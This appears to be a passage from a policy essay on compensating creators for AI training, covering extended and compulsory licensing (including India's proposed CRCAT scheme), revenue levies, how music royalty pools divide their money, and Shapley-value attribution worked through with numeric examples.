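An extended licence, which covers non-members unless they opt out, would be most useful to a developer in fields where few creators belong to a collecting society. Suppose a country has 100,000 photographers, of whom 20,000 are members. An ordinary licence covers only the members' pictures. If 5,000 non-members opt out of an extended licence, it covers the pictures of the other 95,000 photographers. At $100 each, the developer pays $9.5 million, of which $7.5 million belongs to people the society has never dealt with. If half of them never claim their money, the society is left holding $3.75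 million. Unless the law specifies what happens to that money, the society has little reason to look hard for its owners.

An extended licence also makes the society more powerful. In the example, it could license the work of almost five times as many photographers as before, and no rival could easily offer the same coverage. A small developer would save a lot of time but might have no alternative if the price was too high. Denmark has a tribunal that settles disputes over some of these licences, much as the rate courts do for ASCAP and BMI.

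Spain's culture ministry proposed an extended licence for AI in November 2024. Its draft decree would have let representative collecting societies license works for training general-purpose AI models, including works by non-members who hadn't opted out. Many creators' groups objected, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

European law made the Spanish plan especially awkward. If the text and data mining exception covers training, a developer would mostly need the licence for works whose owners had reserved their rights. But many of those owners had reserved them because they didn't want AI companies to use their work, and they might have had to object a second time.

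### India's mandatory licence

An Indian government committee has proposed going much further in a working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*, which the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published on December 8, 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) describes the plan as probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay for the use of copyrighted works in AI training.

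A majority of the eight-member committee wanted AI developers to have an automatic licence to train on every copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. Rightsholders would have a right to payment but could not withhold their works, according to PTI's *Govt panel proposes blanket licence for AI firms to use copyrighted works* (2025). BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* and IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) set out how the system would work:

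1. A developer trains on any works it can lawfully access, without negotiating, and files a form that describes its training data.
2. It owes nothing until it earns money from the AI system. It then pays a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue from that system.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage, which a court can review.
4. The money goes to a new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be existing collecting societies, one for each class of works.
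5. CRCAT pays rightsholders who have registered their works, whether or not they belong to a society.

Developers that trained their models before the law and are earning money from them would also have to pay.

The committee considered extended collective licensing but concluded that no existing model fully met India's needs, according to the Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*. It rejected opt-outs because they unfairly left creators to search for their own work in enormous datasets, as Chaturvedi and Vengattil (2025) report in *Indian AI royalty proposal targets data practices of OpenAI, Google*. That is a good reason not to rely on opt-outs alone, but the committee could have dealt with that burden by requiring developers to ask permission first, as voluntary licences do. It chose not to because it feared that long negotiations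 would hold back start-ups.

### What a share of global revenue would mean

Whether the fee is based on global or Indian revenue matters as much as the percentage. Suppose the rate is 1% of global revenue, and an American developer earns $10 billion worldwide, $500 million of it in India. It would owe $100 million, or 20% of its Indian revenue. If it made $80 million a year in profit from India before the fee, it would do better to leave. If 29 other countries adopted the same rule, the developer would owe a total of 30% of its worldwide revenue.

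An Indian start-up with $1 million in revenue, all earned in India, would owe $10,000. It would also avoid the months of negotiation with record labels that music start-ups went through. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy research centre, thinks the plan would probably benefit Indian model developers at the expense of larger ones. But it worries that disclosing training data in detail would slow innovation, since most companies treat the data as a trade secret.

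In *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, Banerjee (2026), who works for the consumer and competition group CUTS International, is less hopeful about start-ups. Banerjee argues that complicated, uniform rules tend to favour big companies, which can afford the staff to follow them. Both views may be right, because the fee grows with revenue but much of the paperwork doesn't. A simple form for small developers would help.

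Banerjee also objects that AI often creates value indirectly. A search engine may use AI to improve its results but earn its money from advertising. If its revenue is $100 billion, a 1% royalty could be $1 billion or almost nothing, depending on how much of that counts as AI revenue. For a chatbot start-up that sells only subscriptions, all revenue would clearly count.

Takshashila warns that large companies might withdraw their services from India, as platforms did in Canada when a law required them to pay for news. Meta blocked news there, but Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. A developer is less likely to leave India if its rivals stay, and one that leaves might still owe the retroactive fee.

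Payments to individual creators could be tiny. If ten million creators registered and shared the $100 million equally, each would get $10 before CRCAT deducted its costs. People who didn't register would get nothing, although developers could use their work too.

### Objections from both sides

Nasscom, a trade group whose members include Google and Microsoft, dissented from the committee's plan. It called the fee a "tax or levy on innovation" and asked for an exception that would let developers train for free on lawfully accessed works. Rightsholders could opt out of this exception with a machine-readable notice or a contract term. Nasscom's proposal would therefore be better than the committee's for a writer who cares more about keeping their work out of training than about being paid.

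Many rightsholders objected to losing that choice. News publishers said they would have no practical way to withdraw an article after training, according to Storyboard18's *Publishers oppose DPIIT's AI licensing paper, warn of risks to news industry*. *Broadcasters push back on DPIIT AI Copyright proposal, warn of market disruption* (Fazal, 2026) reports that broadcasters also wanted to keep the right to negotiate terms.

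SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* raises a different problem for people who give their work away. Some programmers share code on condition that anyone who builds on it shares the result on the same terms. A mandatory licence could let a company train on that code and keep its model private. The programmers might receive a few dollars they never asked for and lose the condition they cared about.

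*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2026), by the American rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, argues that the licence isn't necessary because voluntary deals are multiplying. The group had counted more than 200 licences that copyright owners had signed or offered over two years, and noted that small AI companies such as Bria and Klay had been among the first to buy them. This is good evidence that a start-up can build a product on licensed work, but weaker evidence that ordinary creators can sell licences, since most of the deals the group names involve large companies. One of those deals, between Disney and OpenAI, collapsed the following month.

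The Alliance also argues that a compulsory licence treats all works as equally valuable. It doesn't have to, because a society can charge every developer the same percentage and still pay more for some works than for others. CISAC's *India’s Generative AI and Copyright Consultation* warns of the opposite danger, that payments tied to commercial success would disadvantage small creators.

India might also break its treaty commitments. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a country may permit copying without the owner's consent only in "certain special cases" that don't conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The Alliance thinks India's plan fails all three parts of this test. Its argument is strongest on the first part, because a licence for every kind of work and every AI developer is hard to describe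 as a special case. The treaty expressly allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for making recordings of songs, but has no such provision for AI.

### A collecting body that cannot refuse

CRCAT would have a monopoly on collecting AI training royalties in India but almost no bargaining power against developers, because it couldn't withhold any works and the government's committee would set the price. ASCAP and BMI can't refuse a licence either, but they can propose a fee and argue for it in court. Creators' income would depend on how well their representatives lobbied the rate committee, which technology companies would also lobby.

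CRCAT would have much more power over creators than ASCAP had in the 1940s, when songwriters it neglected could join BMI. An Indian songwriter who thought CRCAT's payments were unfair would have no alternative. CISAC wants India to build on existing collecting societies instead of creating a central authority. CISAC's members are collecting societies, so they have an interest in that outcome. But Banerjee, who doesn't represent them, has related doubts, describing India's record with collective rights management as mixed and questioning whether the country could run a royalty system for the whole economy.

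### Where the Indian plan stood in December 2026

The plan was still a proposal. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had supported it, and public consultation ended on February 6, 2026, after a 30-day extension. The committee had promised a second paper, on AI-generated works, within about two months of the first. In October the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared the second paper.

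Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court had weakened creators' position. On July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim order against OpenAI. Bansal found, on a first view of the evidence, that OpenAI's training fell within India's fair dealing exception, according to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The ruling isn't final and concerns only the facts of ANI's case.

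Bansal reasoned that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. That reasoning doesn't count against the committee's plan, which would require just one. But if training is already lawful in India, developers don't need the licence, and Parliament would be asking them to pay for something they now get for free. Rightsholders would have less to lose by accepting the plan, because they couldn't stop developers from training on their work anyway.

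### A levy on AI systems

Even if developers don't need permission to train, a government can tax the result and give the money to creators. Many European countries already do something similar with private copying. They add a small charge to the price of products such as phones and blank discs, and collecting societies distribute the money to rightsholders.

Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a levy on generative AI in a 2023 article, *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*. Companies would pay the levy if they offered systems whose output could replace human literary and artistic work. The money would go to collecting societies' social and cultural funds, which could spend it on grants and other support for human creators. Senftleben preferred this to a fee on training, which developers could avoid by moving to a country with looser rules. A levy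 on output would apply to anyone who sold the service in Europe, wherever the training took place.

India's royalty is close to a levy, since it also depends on revenue and gives nobody the right to refuse. But the money would go to registered rightsholders, while Senftleben's levy could support a poet whose work no model had used. Open Future, a European think tank that has proposed its own payment based on revenue from AI systems, considers paying only rightsholders the Indian plan's main weakness.

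A fund can also make larger payments to fewer people. A 1% levy on €5 billion of European AI revenue would raise €50 million. Divided equally among one million creators, that would be €50 each, but it could instead pay for 5,000 grants of €10,000. An illustrator could live on such a grant for several months, while another who had lost just as many commissions might apply and get nothing.

A percentage levy would be easier on small developers than most of the other designs, because they would not have to negotiate licences or file a list of works. Legislators could also exempt companies with low revenue. Creators who object to AI could not keep their work out of a model unless another law let them. Collecting societies would decide which creators deserved support instead of bargaining with developers. A society run by established writers might favour people like its own members, so outsiders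 would need a say in who received the grants.

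## How pooled money is divided among creators

Whether a licence is voluntary or compulsory, somebody has to decide how much of the money each creator gets. American music already has several royalty pools, each for a different right. ASCAP, BMI and the other performing rights organisations collect for public performances of songs, including streams. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which opened in 2021, collects from streaming and download services for copying songs. SoundExchange collects for the recordings that internet and satellite radio stations play. Spotify pays the owners of recordings directly rather than through a pool, as Priest explains.

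### Where a dollar goes

ASCAP pays out 90% of the money it collects and spends the rest on running costs, according to MusicRow's *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.945 Billion in Revenue* (2026). It paid out $1.759 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025* (2026). BMI, which belongs to a private equity firm, paid out 85% of its licensing revenue in the year to June 2025, according to its *Year in Review FY2025* (2025).

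Both societies normally split the payment equally between writers and publishers and send each half separately. BMI's *Royalty Policy Manual* (2025) adds that a songwriter who has given no rights to a publisher receives both halves.

SoundExchange can't choose how to split its royalties because the Copyright Act sets the shares. After SoundExchange deducts its costs, 50% goes to the recording's owner, 45% to the featured performers and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. The performers' money doesn't pass through the label's accounts, so they receive it in cash even if they have unrecouped balances with the label.

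The MLC charges its members nothing, because the law requires streaming services to pay its running costs. But if a songwriter has a publisher, the MLC pays the publisher, and the songwriter's share depends on their contract.

| Pool | Costs | Publisher or label | Creators, paid directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP | 10¢ | 45¢ | 45¢ |
| BMI | 15¢ | 42.5¢ | 42.5¢ |
| SoundExchange, after costs | – | 50¢ | 50¢ |
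| MLC, for a song with a publisher | 0¢ | $1, including the writer's share | 0¢ |

A fixed split like SoundExchange's would greatly change how AI income is divided. If a label received $30 million a year from an AI company for its recordings, featured performers would get $13.5 million and session players and backing singers $1.5 million.

Money from abroad passes through two societies. BMI deducts 3.6% from what foreign societies send it. If a Swedish society kept 15% of an AI developer's dollar for its own costs, an American songwriter and publisher would share about 82 cents.

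### Money without an owner

When the MLC opened, streaming services handed over about $424 million in past royalties that they could not match to the songs' owners. The services knew how often people had streamed each recording, but not always who had written the song. The MLC (2025) reports that it had paid out more than $225 million of this, a little over half, by September 2025.

The MLC's match rate for all the royalties it has processed is much better, at nearly 92%. But according to its 2025 annual report, royalties for that year's use were more than $943 million, and if 8% of that went unmatched, it would be about $75 million.

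Searching for missing owners can get them the money they are owed. In 2025 the MLC enrolled more than 220 rightsholders whose money it had been holding and paid them nearly $4 million, about $18,000 each on average. It also publishes a monthly list of the 3,000 most valuable recordings it can't match and lets songwriters search for their own.

Once money has gone unclaimed for at least three years, the law lets the MLC divide it among the publishers it has identified, according to their market shares. Those publishers must pass on at least half to their songwriters. A large publisher therefore gains when the owner of another song isn't found. The original Google Books settlement had the same conflict of interest.

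An AI pool would start with worse records than the MLC, which has data on more than 52 million songs. A photograph copied from a website may not carry the photographer's name, so a developer could know exactly how often it had used the picture without knowing whom to pay.

### What happens to a bar's licence fee

Performing rights organisations count performances only where counting is worth the cost. ASCAP (2025) describes its methods in comments to the Copyright Office. Streaming services send it electronic lists of what they played, and specialist companies use software to recognise songs on the radio. Television producers file lists of the music in each programme. For large concerts, ASCAP often has to look up the songs itself on fan websites.

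ASCAP divides the fees from most bars, shops and gyms according to performances elsewhere, which it calls a proxy, rather than counting what those businesses play. A song that accounts for 1% of the plays in the proxy receives 1% of the money, whether or not any of those businesses played it.

Using a proxy instead of counting every song makes sense for the membership as a whole. If a bar pays ASCAP $2 a day, or $730 a year, and recording every song its bands play would cost $300, counting would use up 41% of the fee. But a local band that plays only its own songs would get nothing from the proxy unless radio stations or other counted sources also played those songs.

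Members can report such concerts through an ASCAP website called OnStage, and BMI has a similar service. The payments are small because they depend on what the venue paid. If the venue paid $2 for the night, $1.80 is left after costs. A band that played 20 of its own songs would then earn at most 9 cents a song, before any publisher takes its half.

The independent venues' association told the U.S. Copyright Office that proxies favour the most commercially successful songwriters. BMI's rules lend this some support. BMI pays a bonus for the most-streamed songs, and funds it from the general licence fees it collects from businesses such as bars and restaurants, not from the streaming services.

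The PROs replied that tracking every live performance would cost more than it would bring songwriters, and that such venues supply only a small part of their revenue. ASCAP said that if the law required a full count, the venues should pay for it. Better counting also wouldn't help creators who have never joined a PRO. A coalition called RITE Royalties cited surveys in American cities estimating that 45% to 60% of local music creators don't belong to one.

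Richard Paul, an independent songwriter, told the Copyright Office that he had been paid after submitting his set lists. But he said ASCAP doesn't forward those lists to BMI, so co-writers who belong to BMI may not be paid.

### How the PROs treat hits and old songs

ASCAP gives every performance in the same medium the same basic value. A star's song earns more than an unknown writer's because more stations play it. BMI adds a bonus for songs with more than 95,000 radio performances in a quarter. If the ordinary payment were 10 cents a play and the bonus added 2 cents to each play, a song with 94,000 plays would earn $9,400, while one with 96,000 plays, about 2% more, would earn $11,520, or 23% more.

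BMI also pays a bonus for "standards", songs that commercial radio has played at least 2.5 million times since their release. They need some plays in the current quarter to qualify. The bonus rewards lasting popularity, so old songs that were never hits don't receive it.

Reidel (2014), in *Comments of Professor Ivan A. Reidel*, blames the blanket licence for some of the gap between stars and everyone else. Reidel objects, as Justice Stevens did in the CBS case, that newcomers can't compete on price under these licences. Reidel would replace them with online auctions, in which songwriters could even pay stations to play their songs. Being able to pay would help an unknown songwriter with some savings, but a large publisher could outbid them.

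This problem is probably smaller in AI training. A radio station has only so many hours to fill, so playing a star's song leaves less time for an unknown songwriter's, but a developer with a blanket licence can train on both. The unknown songwriter would face difficulty later, when the pool's administrators decide how much each song was worth.

### Four rules for an AI pool

A radio station can list the songs it played, but a song generator doesn't play its training data, and one new song may draw on patterns from millions of recordings. A dollar split equally among 10 million recordings would come to a hundred-thousandth of a cent each.

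A pool could divide its money equally, or according to how much material each member supplies, how often a chatbot retrieves that material, or how much the material contributed to the model or its outputs (an estimate called attribution). It could also divide the money by the strength of each person's legal claim, as the Clearview settlement did.

The table divides $100,000 among four imaginary members. A bestselling novelist supplies 1 million words, an unknown poet 50,000, a company that publishes mass-produced web pages 18 million, and a retired reporter 950,000 from old articles. The retrieval and attribution figures are based on the assumptions that the chatbot fetches the novelist's and company's pages most often and that the reporter's articles helped shape many of its answers.

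| Member | Equal shares | By volume | Per retrieval | By attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | $25,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $55,000 |
| Poet | $25,000 | $250 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Web-page company | $25,000 | $90,000 | $34,000 | $10,000 |
| Retired reporter | $25,000 | $4,750 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

**Equal shares** are cheap to administer and are the best option for the poet. Because everyone on the list is paid the same amount, the pool has to keep out fake members. If the company registered under ten names, it would receive ten of thirteen shares, or about $77,000. Equal shares also give a working writer no financial reason to write another book.

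Paying by volume encourages filler. If a pool pays a dollar for every thousand words and a company can generate them for a cent, the company keeps 99 cents. ASCAP told the Copyright Office that in 2018 it found copyright registrations by Pro Music Rights, a small rival performing rights organization, for millions of "musical works" that seemed to be computer-generated sounds or random titles. BMI complained that Pro Music Rights had estimated its own market share from the number of works it held. Both complaints come from competitors, but they show why a pool shouldn't treat a large catalogue as evidence of use.

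An AI pool could accept only works by human authors. ASCAP admits only works that copyright can protect, but it relies on its members to describe them accurately. Checking millions of anonymous web pages would be harder.

**Payment per retrieval** comes closest to payment per play. It rewards pages that answer common questions, which helps well-known sources and anyone who can guess what people will ask. It can also pay people who copied the facts instead of those who uncovered them. If a newspaper spends $50,000 on an investigation, 20 websites may rewrite the story, since the facts are free to use. A chatbot that chose among the 21 pages at random and paid $10,000 in total would send the newspaper about $476.

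If creators are paid each time their work is retrieved, a reporter with mostly old articles earns little because few people look them up, even if the model learned a great deal from them. One remedy would be to pay for training data from a separate fund and use retrieval fees only for current use.

Paying by **attribution** could give the reporter income for as long as the model earns money. It could also credit an obscure work that had an unusual influence. But attribution is much harder to measure than words or page visits. The most popular way of defining it comes from cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics.

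### The Shapley value, worked out for three catalogues

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the average value a work adds over all the orders in which the works could join the training set. If there are n works, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on a group of works S, then work i receives

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(works before i, plus i) − v(works before i)].

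In a hypothetical example, catalogues A and B are near-duplicates, such as two large collections of similar holiday photographs, and catalogue C contains medical drawings. A model trained on either A or B earns $60,000, and a model trained on both earns $66,000. Adding C always raises earnings by $30,000, so a model trained on all three earns $96,000.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
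|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| A, C, B | $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| B, A, C | $6,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| B, C, A | $6,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| C, A, B | $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| C, B, A | $6,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Average | $33,000 | $33,000 | $30,000 |

The averages add up to the full $96,000. A simpler method, called leave-one-out, measures what the developer would lose by removing one catalogue from the finished set. Removing either A or B alone would cost it only $6,000, while removing C would cost it $30,000. If the pool divided the money in those proportions, C would receive 71%, although most of the revenue depends on having at least one set of holiday photographs.

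The Shapley value gives near-duplicates a larger share, but an owner can exploit this. If A's owner submits the same catalogue twice under different names, the two copies together earn $42,000 and B's payment drops to $24,000, even though the second copy doesn't improve the model. A pool would need to find and merge copies before calculating payments.

Creators' payments would also fall as others with similar work joined the pool. B would have earned $60,000 if A had stayed out. The rule therefore favours an illustrator with an unusual subject over one who copies a popular style, even if the public prefers that style.

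### A royalty scheme for generated art

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed using the Shapley value to pay for individual AI outputs. Nobody knows how much a model would have earned without a particular catalogue, so instead of earnings they used the logarithm of the probability that a model would produce the output.

For example, a model trained only on public domain pictures might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain image. Adding one artist's work raises the chance to one in a thousand, and then adding a second artist's work raises it to one in a hundred. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these are gains of 3 and 1. If the gains were the same whichever artist's work was added first, the first artist would get three-quarters of the royalty and the second would get one-quarter. A catalogue that makes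 the output less likely overall gets nothing.

The researchers tested the method with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They trained an image model on other artists' work, then trained copies of it further on different combinations of the four. For a picture in one painter's style, the method gave that painter the largest share. When a prompt asked for a blend of styles, the method credited the artists named in the prompt.

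A test with a small language model also gave sensible results. The researchers measured how much each of five collections of text helped the model predict a medical abstract. A collection of similar abstracts scored highest, followed by a collection of medical papers. Wikipedia made a small positive contribution, and proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages made a negative one.

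A test with company logos gave a more awkward result. The four catalogues belonged to Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, but the researchers asked for a Coca-Cola or DHL logo. The four owners received nearly equal shares, which Wang and colleagues consider sensible because none of the catalogues was directly relevant. But the scheme always divides the whole royalty, however little the catalogues contributed. A pool could avoid this by paying less when the catalogues' total contribution is small.

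These experiments show that the method can tell a few distinct collections apart, but not that it could fairly divide money among a million illustrators with similar styles. Wang and colleagues expect it to work best with a handful of owners, because the estimate for a very small collection may be mostly noise. They also assume that owners are honest, and they acknowledge that submitting copies could distort the shares.

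Probability is also a doubtful measure of how much revenue a work brings in. A catalogue of common background scenery might make many pictures more likely without making customers pay more for them, while a distinctive character might attract most of the paying users but contribute to only a few outputs.

To set the developer's share, Wang and colleagues suggest including the developer in the Shapley calculation as a participant without whom the works earn nothing. With the three catalogues above, the developer would keep $57,000 of the $96,000. C would get $15,000, and A and B would get $12,000 each. The near-duplicates now earn less than C because the developer can do without either one if it has the other. The calculation ignores the cost of building the model, so a developer would probably want more.

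### What attribution costs, and who can check it

An exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of catalogues. That means 7 models for three catalogues, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. At $1 million a model, the calculation for ten catalogues would cost about $1 billion.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation required. A developer could calculate shares for a small sample of outputs and apply the average to all its revenue. It could also test a random selection of combinations of sources, or estimate each source's contribution while the model is training. The last method avoids repeated training, but it normally scores the data against test examples chosen in advance, so it doesn't automatically show which sources contributed to a song that a user requests a year later.

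Searching for copied passages takes much less computation than measuring how each work influenced an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a language model's answer that match its training text word for word, usually within seconds. But a match doesn't prove that the model got the sentence from that page, and a writer can influence an answer even if the model repeats none of their words. Software that looks for similar pictures or melodies has the same weakness, since it might credit a song that resembles the output even if the model would have produced the same thing without it.

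The commercial systems of Klay, Sureel, ProRata and Bria have these problems too. Creators need a way to check the companies' estimates, because even a small change in the formula could move money from one catalogue to another.

An auditor could train a small model with and without a few randomly chosen catalogues, then check the difference against the system's scores for those catalogues. This could show whether the system consistently overpays some catalogues, though it wouldn't verify each songwriter's payment.

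For now, attribution looks more useful for dividing money between large catalogues than between individual creators. A pool could use it to estimate that one publisher's books contributed 20% and another's 10%, then divide each publisher's share among its authors by a simpler rule. Small creators who own their rights would still have the noisiest estimates, unless the pool grouped their works together.

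### Mixing the rules

A pool can combine more than one rule. If the four-member pool divided $20,000 equally and $80,000 by attribution, the novelist would get $49,000, the poet $9,000, the web-page company $13,000 and the retired reporter $29,000. The poet would earn almost twice as much as under attribution alone, while the novelist would still earn the most. But the equal part would again encourage the company to register under several names.

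Payout minimums also matter when the amounts are tiny. BMI won't send less than $2 by direct deposit and holds smaller sums for up to 12 quarters. A creator who earned 10 cents a quarter would have $1.20 after three years and would never be paid. A pool for millions of creators might have to hold small balances for longer or spend them on grants.

Whoever writes the rules will have to decide how much to favour creators whose work was used years ago. Paying for past influence could support a retired photographer or a dead author's heirs, but it leaves less for people making new work. If a developer replaces its model with one trained on different material, attribution-based payments to the earlier creators may stop. If the new model is trained on the old one's outputs, some influence may remain even though the original works are no longer in the training data.

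From 1960 to 2001, a consent decree regulated how ASCAP divided money among its members. The government then gave up most of that control, partly because it had no practical way to judge whether a new formula reflected what the music was worth. It concluded that members could protect themselves better by moving to BMI or SESAC. Members of India's proposed AI collective would have no rival society to move to.
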